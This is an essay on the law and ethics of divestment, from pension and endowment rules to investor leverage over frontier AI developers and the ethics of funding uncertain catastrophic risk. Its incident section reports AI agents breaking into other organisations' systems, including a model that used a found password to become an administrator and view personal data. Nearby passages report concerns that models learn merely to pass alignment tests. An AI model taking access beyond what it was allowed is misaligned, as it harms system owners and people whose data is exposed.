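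Federal rules on the subject have changed with the president. In 2020, the first Trump administration told private pension plans to consider only financial factors. The Biden administration's 2022 replacement let them weigh the economic effects of climate change and consider what their members wanted. It also let them use other grounds as a tiebreaker between two financially equal funds. A Texas court upheld that rule, but the Labor Department stopped defending it on appeal in May 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Government Reopens Discussion of Private Pension Investments Expectations*.

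The department has since proposed two rules of its own. The first, the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), came out in March and would give employers a safe harbor from claims of imprudence if they follow set steps when choosing the funds on a 401(k) menu. The second, proposed on November 23, deals with ESG directly. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, reports that it would abolish the tiebreaker and the provision on members' wishes, and would apply the duty of loyalty to shareholder votes. The public has 60 days to comment. An official said that plans would "very rarely" find an ESG fund appropriate. Only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered one in 2025, and those funds held less than 1% of the plans' assets on average.

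The two provisions resemble the exceptions Megarry left open in Cowan. The tiebreaker can fairly be criticized, because two funds are seldom exactly equal and an employer with a favorite cause may be too quick to call them so. Ignoring members' wishes is harder to defend in a 401(k), because a worker who picks a fund without tobacco bears the cost herself and her colleagues can pick something else. As You Sow, a shareholder campaign group, objects to the proposal in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). The labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, says the proposal would stop plans from advancing political agendas.

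### University endowments

An American university's endowment usually combines two kinds of money. Donors give some of it for a particular purpose, such as scholarships or cancer research, and the university holds these restricted gifts as a trustee. The rest is unrestricted money that the university owns outright and has chosen to save. About 80% of Harvard's endowment is restricted.

The university must invest both unrestricted money and restricted gifts prudently, but its duty of loyalty differs between them. It can generally invest unrestricted money in its own best interests, so a divestment that costs almost nothing may be defensible. It must manage a restricted gift solely for the gift's purpose. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that acting from any other motive breaches this duty, even if the university gains nothing and the gift loses nothing.

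They conclude that a university may divest only if doing so is consistent with its purposes of research and education, which satisfies loyalty, and if the effect on the whole portfolio is reasonable in light of those purposes, which satisfies prudence. As a quick check of loyalty, they suggest asking whether the university could lawfully spend money directly on the same cause. A charity that fights lung disease has a good case for avoiding tobacco because it can pay for clinics that help people quit smoking. A university that could not donate to a campaign against coal has a poor case for selling coal shares to support one.

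Pooling makes the first condition much harder to meet. Universities invest their restricted gifts together, so a divestment has to suit the purpose of every gift. Avoiding tobacco suits a gift for cancer research well enough, but not one for a chair in medieval history. A university might argue that selling will calm student protesters and so help it to teach. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reply that calming protesters would hardly advance research on pancreatic cancer, and that trustees who used this defense in court would be admitting that they had given in to "extortion". They concede that protecting the university's reputation is a plausible reason for divesting unrestricted money, though they know of no credible way to measure the benefit. Under Green's test for English charities, trustees need only make a reasonable judgment about that benefit.

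Schanzenbach and Sitkoff allow one possible exception, for an activity so abhorrent that public policy lets every charity avoid investing in it. The few precedents mostly concern racial and similar discrimination. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think the exception needs outside validation, such as legislation, and not just the views of a vocal group. Apartheid and the atrocities in Darfur would qualify because lawmakers had acted against both. The University of California's regents were nervous even about divesting over apartheid. In July 1986 they voted to divest $3.1 billion from companies tied to South Africa, but only after the governor had agreed to sign a law making the state cover any liability they incurred.

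Requiring outside validation spares trustees from deciding for themselves which wrongs are bad enough to justify divestment, but it also prevents a university from acting before politicians do. Yale began selling shares over South Africa in 1978, eight years before Congress passed its sanctions. Legislatures are also unreliable judges of abhorrence, since Schanzenbach and Sitkoff count 38 states with laws against boycotting Israel, whatever one thinks of that conflict. Their requirement is sensible legal advice for a cautious trustee, but it is a poor test of whether an activity is abhorrent.

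Universities have rarely had to defend ethical divestment in court. For a long time only state attorneys general and dissenting board members could sue, and they seldom did. Most states now also let donors sue over restricted gifts, so the risk of a lawsuit is growing.

### Should a university be neutral?

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff go further and argue that universities should promise never to divest, even where the law allows it. Investing only for risk and return almost guarantees that a university will avoid legal trouble. A university that leaves the possibility open also has to consider each new petition. Several universities adopted rules for divesting over genocide or apartheid, expecting to use them rarely, and then found themselves in a bitter argument over whether either word describes Israel's policies.

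Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's argument from principle is that a neutral university should not divest on ethical grounds, because doing so amounts to "speaking with the endowment". The 1967 Kalven Report, by a University of Chicago committee, described the university as "the home and sponsor of critics" and not itself a critic. A university that takes official positions makes it harder for its members to disagree with those positions. At least 41 major institutions, including Harvard, Yale and Stanford, have recently adopted some form of neutrality.

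The best reply is that an owner can't avoid acting. The university, or a manager it has chosen, votes its shares or leaves the decision to other owners, and it spends the dividends either way. The Kalven Report itself said that a university that owns property has to act as an institution whatever it does, and that in exceptional cases its holdings might conflict so badly with important social values that it should consider the consequences.

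This reply doesn't show that owning a share endorses the company. A university with an index fund owns a little of almost everything, and people don't assume it approves of it all. Selling shares publicly makes a much clearer statement than holding them. The neutrality argument is therefore strong against divesting to create stigma, which works only if the university takes a side in public. It is weak against the taint and benefit arguments, because a university can act on those without a public statement. When Harvard sold its tobacco shares in 1990 without telling anyone, no researcher could have felt pressure to agree with the decision.

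An industry can also attack research itself, as tobacco companies did by misusing studies they had paid for. A university that refuses to own such companies can say they conflict with its purpose. This would help it meet the first of Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's conditions without taking a position on anything outside its work.

Trustees may also defend divestment on purely financial grounds, since investors may treat systemic risk, a danger to the whole economy, as a financial matter. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that using environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors to improve returns for a given level of risk is ordinary investing. The Ashden Trust's earlier policy also gave financial reasons for avoiding fossil fuels, including that the shares were overvalued and that warming beyond 2°C would be costly for the global economy.

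Only the first of those is a reason to sell. By the universal-owner argument, systemic risk is a better reason to keep the shares and vote for lower emissions than to sell them, because selling does not protect the rest of the portfolio. Under the Labor Department's November proposal, an American pension plan would need to show that such a vote served its members' financial interests. A plan that owns a little of every company might be able to show this, but it would be hard to prove.

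### What each kind of fund may do

The table gives the position in December 2026. It follows Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's reading of the law on endowments, which few courts have tested.

| Fund | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pension fund | Seek the best return for the risk; take advice; diversify | Exclude companies if members probably agree and there is no risk of significant loss | Give up members' returns for the trustees' own views |
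| Charity in England and Wales | Further its purposes, normally by seeking the best return; obey any ban in its governing document | Exclude investments that may conflict with its purposes, after weighing the cost | Make moral statements at the charity's expense |
| American private pension plan | Act prudently and only to provide members' benefits | Weigh ESG factors that affect risk and return; use the tiebreaker, unless the proposed rule abolishes it | Accept lower returns or more risk for other aims |
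| American university: unrestricted money | Invest prudently and in the university's interests | Divest at little cost if this serves research and education | Divest for a cause outside its purposes, except perhaps an abhorrent activity |
| American university: restricted gifts | Invest prudently and solely for each gift's purpose | Divest if this fits the purpose of every gift in the pool | Divest from mixed motives, even at no cost |
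| American state or city pension fund | Follow state and local law, including any order to divest | Varies by state; Maryland's court accepted a very small cost | Varies by state; some restrict the use of ESG factors |
| Norway's oil fund | Follow the government's guidelines | Engage with companies; lift existing exclusions | Add new exclusions on ethical grounds while the interim guidelines apply |

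## Whether investors could influence frontier AI companies

Frontier AI developers need far more outside money than tobacco or oil companies do, so investors who refuse to finance them might achieve more than earlier campaigners did by selling shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $93.5 billion initial public offering in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that $91.6 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

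### Where the money comes from

At the same time, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All seven make chips or sell computing, so Anthropic will probably spend some of the money buying from them. A moral appeal is unlikely to deter investors who also sell to the company they are financing.

The IPO valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The price was above the range the company had first suggested, and the sale was larger than SpaceX's (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed its shares in June.

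OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. It filed for an IPO in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), but is still raising money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI expected, so it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and plans to list in the first half of 2027. It had raised $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

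Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, but even they use outside money for the data centers that train and run their models. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture worth about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana, and paid for much of it by selling debt.

| Source of money | Example | Is it new money for AI development? |
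|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 | Yes |
| State investment funds | Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 | Yes, when they join a round |
| Technology partners | Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares | Yes, though some of it returns to them as payment |
| Stock listing | Anthropic's $93.5 billion IPO | Yes, for the 98% of the shares that Anthropic itself sold |
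| Data-center debt | The joint venture in Louisiana | Yes, but it pays for a particular site |
| Index funds and others buying on the stock exchange | Trading in Anthropic's shares since November 19 | No |

Index funds can still help a company indirectly, because investors in an IPO will pay a little more for the shares if they expect index funds to buy them later.

Investors will have more chances to refuse Anthropic funding, because its computing commitments far exceed its cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's pre-listing filing, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The November sales brought its cash to nearly $250 billion, before fees. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and will have to get the other $550 billion or so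 from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

### Who controls the companies

An investor who bought $1 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO owns about 0.07% of the company and has almost no say in what it does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and the technology partners' shares carry no votes.

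Public shareholders could matter if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the public shareholders' vote. The share disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it. According to Mowshowitz, the trust is less secure than it looks because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

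Other developers give outsiders little more power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control Meta and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are exceptions, since each share has one vote and no single owner has a majority. They are also among the main backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, so shareholders who want to influence frontier AI by voting probably have a better chance there than at the developers.

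Limited shareholder power is not necessarily bad for safety. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Shareholders who wanted faster growth could not have voted him down, but neither could shareholders who wanted a longer delay.

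### Refusing new money

In a hypothetical oversubscribed round, a developer offers $20 billion of new shares and investors ask for $60 billion worth. A pension fund that was due to get $1 billion of the shares refuses them because it thinks the company is endangering people. The company sells those shares to another investor and still raises $20 billion, so the refusal has no effect on what it can build.

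Suppose a bank refuses to lend $1 billion for a data center that will cost $1.2 billion, and the builder can't find another lender before its electricity contract lapses. The builder has to give up the site, and any developer that was counting on it for 3% of its computing next year loses that capacity.

Few lenders are that hard to replace. Banks, private credit funds and bond investors all compete to finance data centers, and a company as rich as Meta could pay for a site itself. A small builder that borrows against one contract is more exposed to lenders' refusal, but many lenders would probably still have to refuse, as banks did with coal. They would also have to decide which uses to refuse, because the same building can train a frontier model or store hospital records.

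OpenAI's recent fundraising lies between the two cases. When a company can't find enough buyers, an investor who withholds $1 billion may leave it with $1 billion less. The company can respond by lowering its price, which costs it little at these valuations. Selling $20 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion means selling 1.6% of OpenAI, compared with 1.4% at the valuation it first wanted. Raising $20 billion instead of $30 billion is a more serious loss. The investors who stayed away were probably worried about the price or profits, so OpenAI's difficulty shows that a shortage of money is possible, but not that ethical objections could cause one.

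A modest boycott of Anthropic's IPO would have cost the company little. If investors' refusal to buy had lowered the share price by 5%, from $83 to about $79, Anthropic would have had to issue some 58 million more shares, about a third of 1% of the company, to raise the same amount.

Kemp and colleagues argue that investors have the most influence in the primary market. Investors have already missed the best opportunities to use that influence with Anthropic. OpenAI's IPO will probably be the next big opportunity, and refusing to buy shares in it would have more effect if investor demand were still weak.

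### Whether refusal helps less careful rivals

Investors who worry about safety are likely to favor the developers they consider careful, so refusing to fund any frontier developer would hurt those developers most. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $50 billion, with worried investors supplying $10 billion to the more careful company and $1 billion to its rival. If these investors refuse both and nobody replaces them, the careful company spends $40 billion and the rival spends $49 billion. Total spending falls by 11%, but the less careful company's share of it rises from 50% to 55%.

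Whether refusing to invest makes the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. If any company could cause a catastrophe by building a powerful enough model, slowing all of them down helps. If the main danger is that a reckless company will build such a model first, refusing to invest makes things worse. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which of these is the case, and this is probably the most important disagreement about using financial pressure on the industry.

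Refusing to invest also favors companies that don't need outside investors, such as Alphabet and Meta, and those willing to take money from anyone. If a university gives up its place in a funding round, a state fund with fewer scruples may take it. In a 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, Amodei defended seeking investment from Gulf states even though he expected it to enrich dictators.

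Investors could instead finance only developers that meet certain conditions, but they would have to judge which developers are careful, and a careful company may still race. Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it said in its filing that it would lose to rivals if that failed, according to Mowshowitz. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would carry out most of its other proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay suggests that it can slow down on its own a little more than he concluded.

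Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks it is risky to race toward models that build improved versions of themselves, and that he favors both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Binding rules would keep rivals from pressing ahead when one company slows down, at least within the countries that enforced them. If investors can help bring about such rules, that would probably matter more than withholding money.

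### Stigma

A campaign to stigmatize AI companies would get plenty of publicity. If a large pension fund publicly refused to buy shares in OpenAI's IPO, citing the danger to human life, the decision would be news around the world.

AI companies may also be unusually sensitive to disapproval, because they compete for a small number of highly skilled people. Kemp and colleagues describe how Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze images from American military drones, and Google then decided not to renew its contract. They add that a company with a dominant founder can change quickly once somebody persuades the founder.

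A company's policy can change back just as quickly. Google dropped its ban on developing technologies likely to cause overall harm in 2025, and OpenAI had lifted its restrictions on military uses the year before. *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, a Business and Human Rights Centre briefing about pension money and military AI, describes both reversals. It also reports that Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% during a backlash over OpenAI's work for the military, as users moved to competitors. The backlash therefore hurt one developer and helped the others, which is useful to a campaign that wants companies to compete on safety, but not to one that wants less frontier AI.

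Anthropic's promise to share its wealth could weaken any stigma from divestment, because the people who benefit will have a reason to want the company's share price to rise. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the IPO price, into a Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes this as one of several plans by AI companies to make up for the disruption their technology may cause.

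### What investors have done

Institutional investors have so far mostly asked for information or urged caution. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and on 60 interviews. The researchers asked what investors could realistically aim for and what support they would need. Most participants dealt mainly with listed shares and worked in stewardship departments, which vote on shares and talk to companies. When the study appeared in April, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed, so these departments could reach the two companies only through backers such as Microsoft and Amazon.

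SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds linked to American trade unions, has been more confrontational. In October it asked three of the banks arranging Anthropic's IPO to postpone it, and in November it urged pension funds to be cautious about buying the shares. The IPO went ahead, priced above its original range. On November 30 the group filed shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each to disclose what it earns from AI and how much it would need to earn to justify its spending, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*.

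The proposal at Amazon has the best chance of winning a vote, since the founders control Alphabet and Meta, and Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle. But all four proposals are about financial returns. If the companies' answers were disappointing, they might build fewer data centers, and if the answers were good, investors might pay for more. The proposals could therefore slow AI development or speed it up, but neither would make the models safer.

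The Business and Human Rights Centre's briefing is more relevant to new money. The Centre and its partners linked at least 182 pension funds to 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. The pension funds' money typically reaches these companies through a venture capital fund. Pension funds and other institutions supply nearly all of the fund's money, while its managers put in less than 5% and choose which companies to invest in.

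A pension fund therefore has the most power before it signs. If it plans to commit $100 million to a venture fund for ten years, it can insist on a contract that requires the managers to avoid certain companies or report on military uses. Once it has signed, it may have no right to object when they choose an AI developer. The Centre recommends writing such conditions into contracts, setting red lines and abstaining from high-risk AI investments. It expects some pension funds to fear losing access to the best managers, but argues that norms will shift if several funds ask for the same safeguards. That is plausible, but a popular manager can refuse them all if other investors are waiting. The count of 182 funds does not show how much money each one supplied.

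Engagement suits AI better than tobacco in one respect. Much of the harm people fear from AI would depend on how developers test, secure and release their models, and developers can change those practices without leaving the business. Competition between developers may also be less of an obstacle for a very large investor. A pension fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic gains little when one of them beats another, so it can ask all of them to accept the same safety rule.

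This faces serious obstacles. Founders can ignore the request at several of these companies, and the fund has no votes at OpenAI or at unlisted Chinese developers. American investors also have to worry about competition law. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to make coal companies produce less. A joint request that developers slow down could lead to a similar lawsuit, but a request to publish their safety tests would be much easier to defend.

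### Four conditions for a successful campaign

Kemp and colleagues argue that investor campaigns work best when they are well organized and have a clear villain, a better alternative for the money, and investors with real leverage. They rated advanced AI on each condition in 2024, but their ratings need some revision.

| Condition | Rating in 2024 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A clear villain | Mixed | Mixed, but developers' own warnings give campaigners more to use |
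| A better alternative | Mixed | Still mixed |
| An organized campaign | None | Campaigns against superintelligence and against military AI, but apparently no large one asking investors to leave frontier AI |
| Investor leverage | Medium | Low over listed shares and oversubscribed rounds; higher over weak rounds and loans that are hard to replace |

They hesitated to call AI developers villains because the same companies work on dangerous systems and on safety. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the code of a language model because it feared misuse, although one might ask why it built the model at all. Since then, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In September one of its researchers resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Campaigners could expose tobacco companies as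 liars because the companies had denied the danger for decades. It is harder to expose an AI developer that admits the danger, though the developer has to explain why it continues.

Having an alternative to invest in matters because people respond to heroes as well as villains. Kemp and colleagues cite an online experiment with 1,500 Americans in which a hero in the story shaped their views on climate risk more than anything else did. An investor who leaves oil can put money into a new wind farm. Investors who leave frontier AI could finance safety research or narrow medical systems, but these do not replace a general-purpose model the way wind power replaces coal power. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so some people see it as a hero and others as the most misleading villain. A campaign can still manage without an alternative, as Kemp and colleagues point out the campaign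 against nuclear weapons has done.

The campaign has changed most since 2024. ControlAI now campaigns to stop anyone from creating superintelligent AI, and its supporters include a former British defense secretary and a former OpenAI employee. But it wants coordination to prevent the technology and does not focus on investors. Campaigners who do focus on investors usually object to weapons and surveillance. *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* (Lamkin, 2026) describes two years of quarterly protests by a Palestinian group against the state's investments in companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies. *Washington State invests my pension in genocide. I'm demanding divestment* (Resilience, 2026) describes similar demands by workers across the United States. These protesters could become allies of a campaign against frontier AI, but they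 might be satisfied if developers stopped working for armies.

Kemp and colleagues recommended that investors start by engaging with companies whose technologies can do both good and harm. Investors would draw up one watchlist of companies that might develop something dangerous and another of customers likely to misuse it. They would then agree on guidelines with the companies, such as disclosing contracts in sensitive areas, and put more pressure on any company that refused. The plan is sensible but may be too slow. It would give shareholders five to ten years to change a company, depending on how urgent the threat is, while AI developers now release new frontier models within months of each other.

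### The debate about selling

People who worry about AI have argued on internet forums for years about whether to own shares in AI companies. In *Ethical AI investments?*, one investor describes selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after hearing an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The investor didn't expect the sale to change anything, but did not want to "invest in the end of humanity". Someone replied that if there are any ethically safe AI investments, they may be in the largest technology companies, because those companies are not short of cash. On that view, a start-up's funding round is the worst place to put money. This ranking is right if the aim is to avoid speeding up AI.

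Supporters of divestment argue that one fund's investment in a developer attracts others, because other funds may take it as a good sign and lenders may feel safer. Supporters also expect an unprofitable and unpopular industry to be easier to regulate. Opponents reply that a company that gets money from one investor will take less from another, and that AI is so popular with investors that a few investors selling their shares can't matter.

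Each side is right about a different kind of investment. A well-known fund that leads a start-up's first round can attract other investors. Someone who sells $1 million of Anthropic shares on the stock exchange is selling less than a millionth of the company, and other investors are unlikely to notice. Some supporters of divestment answer that when everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny contribution to the danger is too much. But by the same reasoning, a tiny reduction in the danger also matters, and an investor who keeps the shares and gives the profits to safety research could easily reduce the danger more than they add to it.

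A reader of an essay by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared AI safety donors who invest in AI companies to climate donors who invest in oil companies, and told them to divest. The shares are still a reasonable hedge for a donor who has no influence over policy, since safety work may need the most money if AI companies thrive. But an adviser who might have to recommend pausing AI development has a good reason to sell, even if the sale doesn't affect the companies. A pause could wipe out much of her savings if she kept the shares, so selling them would make it easier for her to give honest advice.

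## Whether uncertain and disputed harm can make financing frontier AI wrong

Trustees who sold tobacco shares could point to people who had already died from smoking. Investors who object to frontier AI mostly fear a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and well-informed people disagree about whether it will. Their objection can hold even if selling wouldn't work, but only if the companies are doing something wrong now.

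### Harms that need no forecast

In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. An investor can judge these allegations as she would complaints about any consumer product. If the states prove them, the harm is social injury in the ordinary sense, because the product hurt the company's customers.

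AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, have also broken into other organizations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents took part. California has sued OpenAI over the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to real systems. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, and then looked at somebody's personal information.

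Critics allege much worse harm in war. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that Claude was "directly implicated" in American strikes that killed 150 people, 120 of them children. An investor would need to know what Claude contributed to the strikes before holding Anthropic responsible, just as Norway's Council on Ethics had to establish how the Israeli army used Caterpillar's bulldozers.

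These accusations support a narrower objection than most AI campaigners want to make. A developer can protect teenagers better, isolate its test computers properly and refuse military contracts without giving up frontier AI. If every lawsuit succeeded, an investor would have a reason to demand better conduct, and perhaps to sell if she didn't get it, but that would not show that building more capable models is wrong.

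The incidents are also evidence about the future, which is how the Norwegian council used Total's record in Burma. The incidents show that developers do not fully control the models they already have. But breaking into a website is very far from killing everyone, and experts disagree about whether AI will ever go that far.

### What the experts disagree about

Some of the most alarming estimates of AI risk come from people who build the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within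 the next decade.

In August 2026, however, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. It had called the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating is compatible with Amodei's estimate because it covers only the models Anthropic had by July 15, whereas Amodei was talking about everything anyone may go on to build.

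METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reasoning should worry an investor more than the word "low" suggests, because her money will pay for more capable models.

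In November METR reported on the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, but the redactions leave shareholders unable to check METR's conclusion.

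Other researchers doubt the scenario that leads to catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and in their tests expert reviewers firmly rejected frontier agents' papers. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate.

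The rejected papers are weak evidence about the models of 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did last year. The point about slow organizations is harder to dismiss, because faster progress in a laboratory doesn't make hospitals or ministries change faster. But it applies less to an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers than to the spread of useful AI, because the agent doesn't need the hospital to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

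There are no widely accepted estimates of the danger from AI like those that campaigners against fossil fuels could cite. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to pass.

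### Two investors who disagree about the odds

An investor doesn't have to settle this dispute if both sides' estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are considering investing in the same AI developer. Both expect its models to save a million lives by speeding up medical research. Ruth thinks the company's work adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. Daniel thinks it adds one in 100,000.

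Multiplying the number of deaths by the added probability gives the expected deaths.

| | Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1 million |
| Daniel | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 million |
| Break-even | 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

Ruth should conclude that the company does far more harm than good, and Daniel should conclude that it does far more good than harm. Their disagreement matters because their estimates lie on opposite sides of 1 in 8,000. If Daniel's estimate were 1 in 1,000, he would still think Ruth's was ten times too high, but he would have to agree that the company does more harm than good.

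The calculation shows why a small probability can justify a strong objection. But a campaigner could use the same calculation to condemn almost any new technology by claiming a 1-in-5,000 chance that it causes extinction. The estimate therefore needs some support, such as a plausible account of how the disaster would happen or warning signs in existing models. Both exist for frontier AI, although neither yields a reliable number.

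The expected benefits are just as uncertain. If Ruth came to believe the models would save 100 million lives, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 80, and she would have to approve of the company even though her estimate of the danger hadn't changed. She might reasonably refuse, because saving a cancer patient doesn't entitle anyone to gamble with the lives of that patient's neighbors. Many people also think a favorable average outcome isn't enough to justify gambling with everyone's life.

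The calculation also concerns the company and not what Ruth's own money adds, which is nothing if she buys existing shares.

### Social injury and the bystander

*The Ethical Investor* defines social injury as a harmful impact, and the definition particularly covers companies that break rules protecting health and safety. Many of these rules exist to reduce risk, so a company can meet the definition even if no disaster follows. A factory owner who chains the fire exits shut breaks such a rule whether or not the building ever burns. An AI developer that ignored California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, would also meet the definition.

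A developer that obeyed the law while building something its own staff thought might kill everyone would be a harder case, because a university committee would have to treat the danger itself as an injury. Yale came close to this in 2014, when it called climate change a grave threat to human welfare, but it could rely on broad scientific agreement. A committee that required a moral consensus on campus would probably decline to act on AI, because it would first have to decide which experts were right.

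The Kew Gardens principle is more useful here, because bystanders rarely know exactly what is happening. Its proximity condition is easy to meet. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors, which anyone who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO could have read. Few shareholders in any industry have had such a plain warning from the company itself. The capability condition is much harder to meet, since the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. Investors also aren't clearly the last resort, because legislators have far more power to act. But a legislature's inaction doesn't excuse a shareholder.

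How great the need is depends on the probability of harm, which is disputed. Several of Kitty Genovese's neighbors faced similar uncertainty when they heard a scream and couldn't tell what it meant. Somebody in that position should at least go to the window, even without being sure that a crime is taking place, because looking takes little effort and the possible harm is great. She doesn't yet have to fight anyone.

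An investor who doesn't know how dangerous frontier AI is can ask for evidence. She could vote for a resolution that requires a company to show an independent group everything relevant to catastrophic risk and to make the group's conclusions public, even if some details stay secret. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) reports that in October 2026 investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations of companies on AI governance, including board oversight and assessments of impact. These are reasonable requests while the size of the danger is unknown. But if a shareholder repeatedly asks for evidence and receives only redacted pages, she has a stronger reason to sell than she had at the start.

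### Whether imposing a risk is already wrong

The taint argument applies only if there is a wrong for the shareholder to share in. If the only wrong is a future catastrophe, nobody can know today whether Anthropic's shareholders are complicit. The complicity of someone who bought shares in 2026 would depend on events in, say, 2035, which seems a strange way to judge the purchase.

It makes more sense to judge people by the risks they impose on others. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. The man has still done something terrible, and a friend who lent him the gun for that purpose shares the blame.

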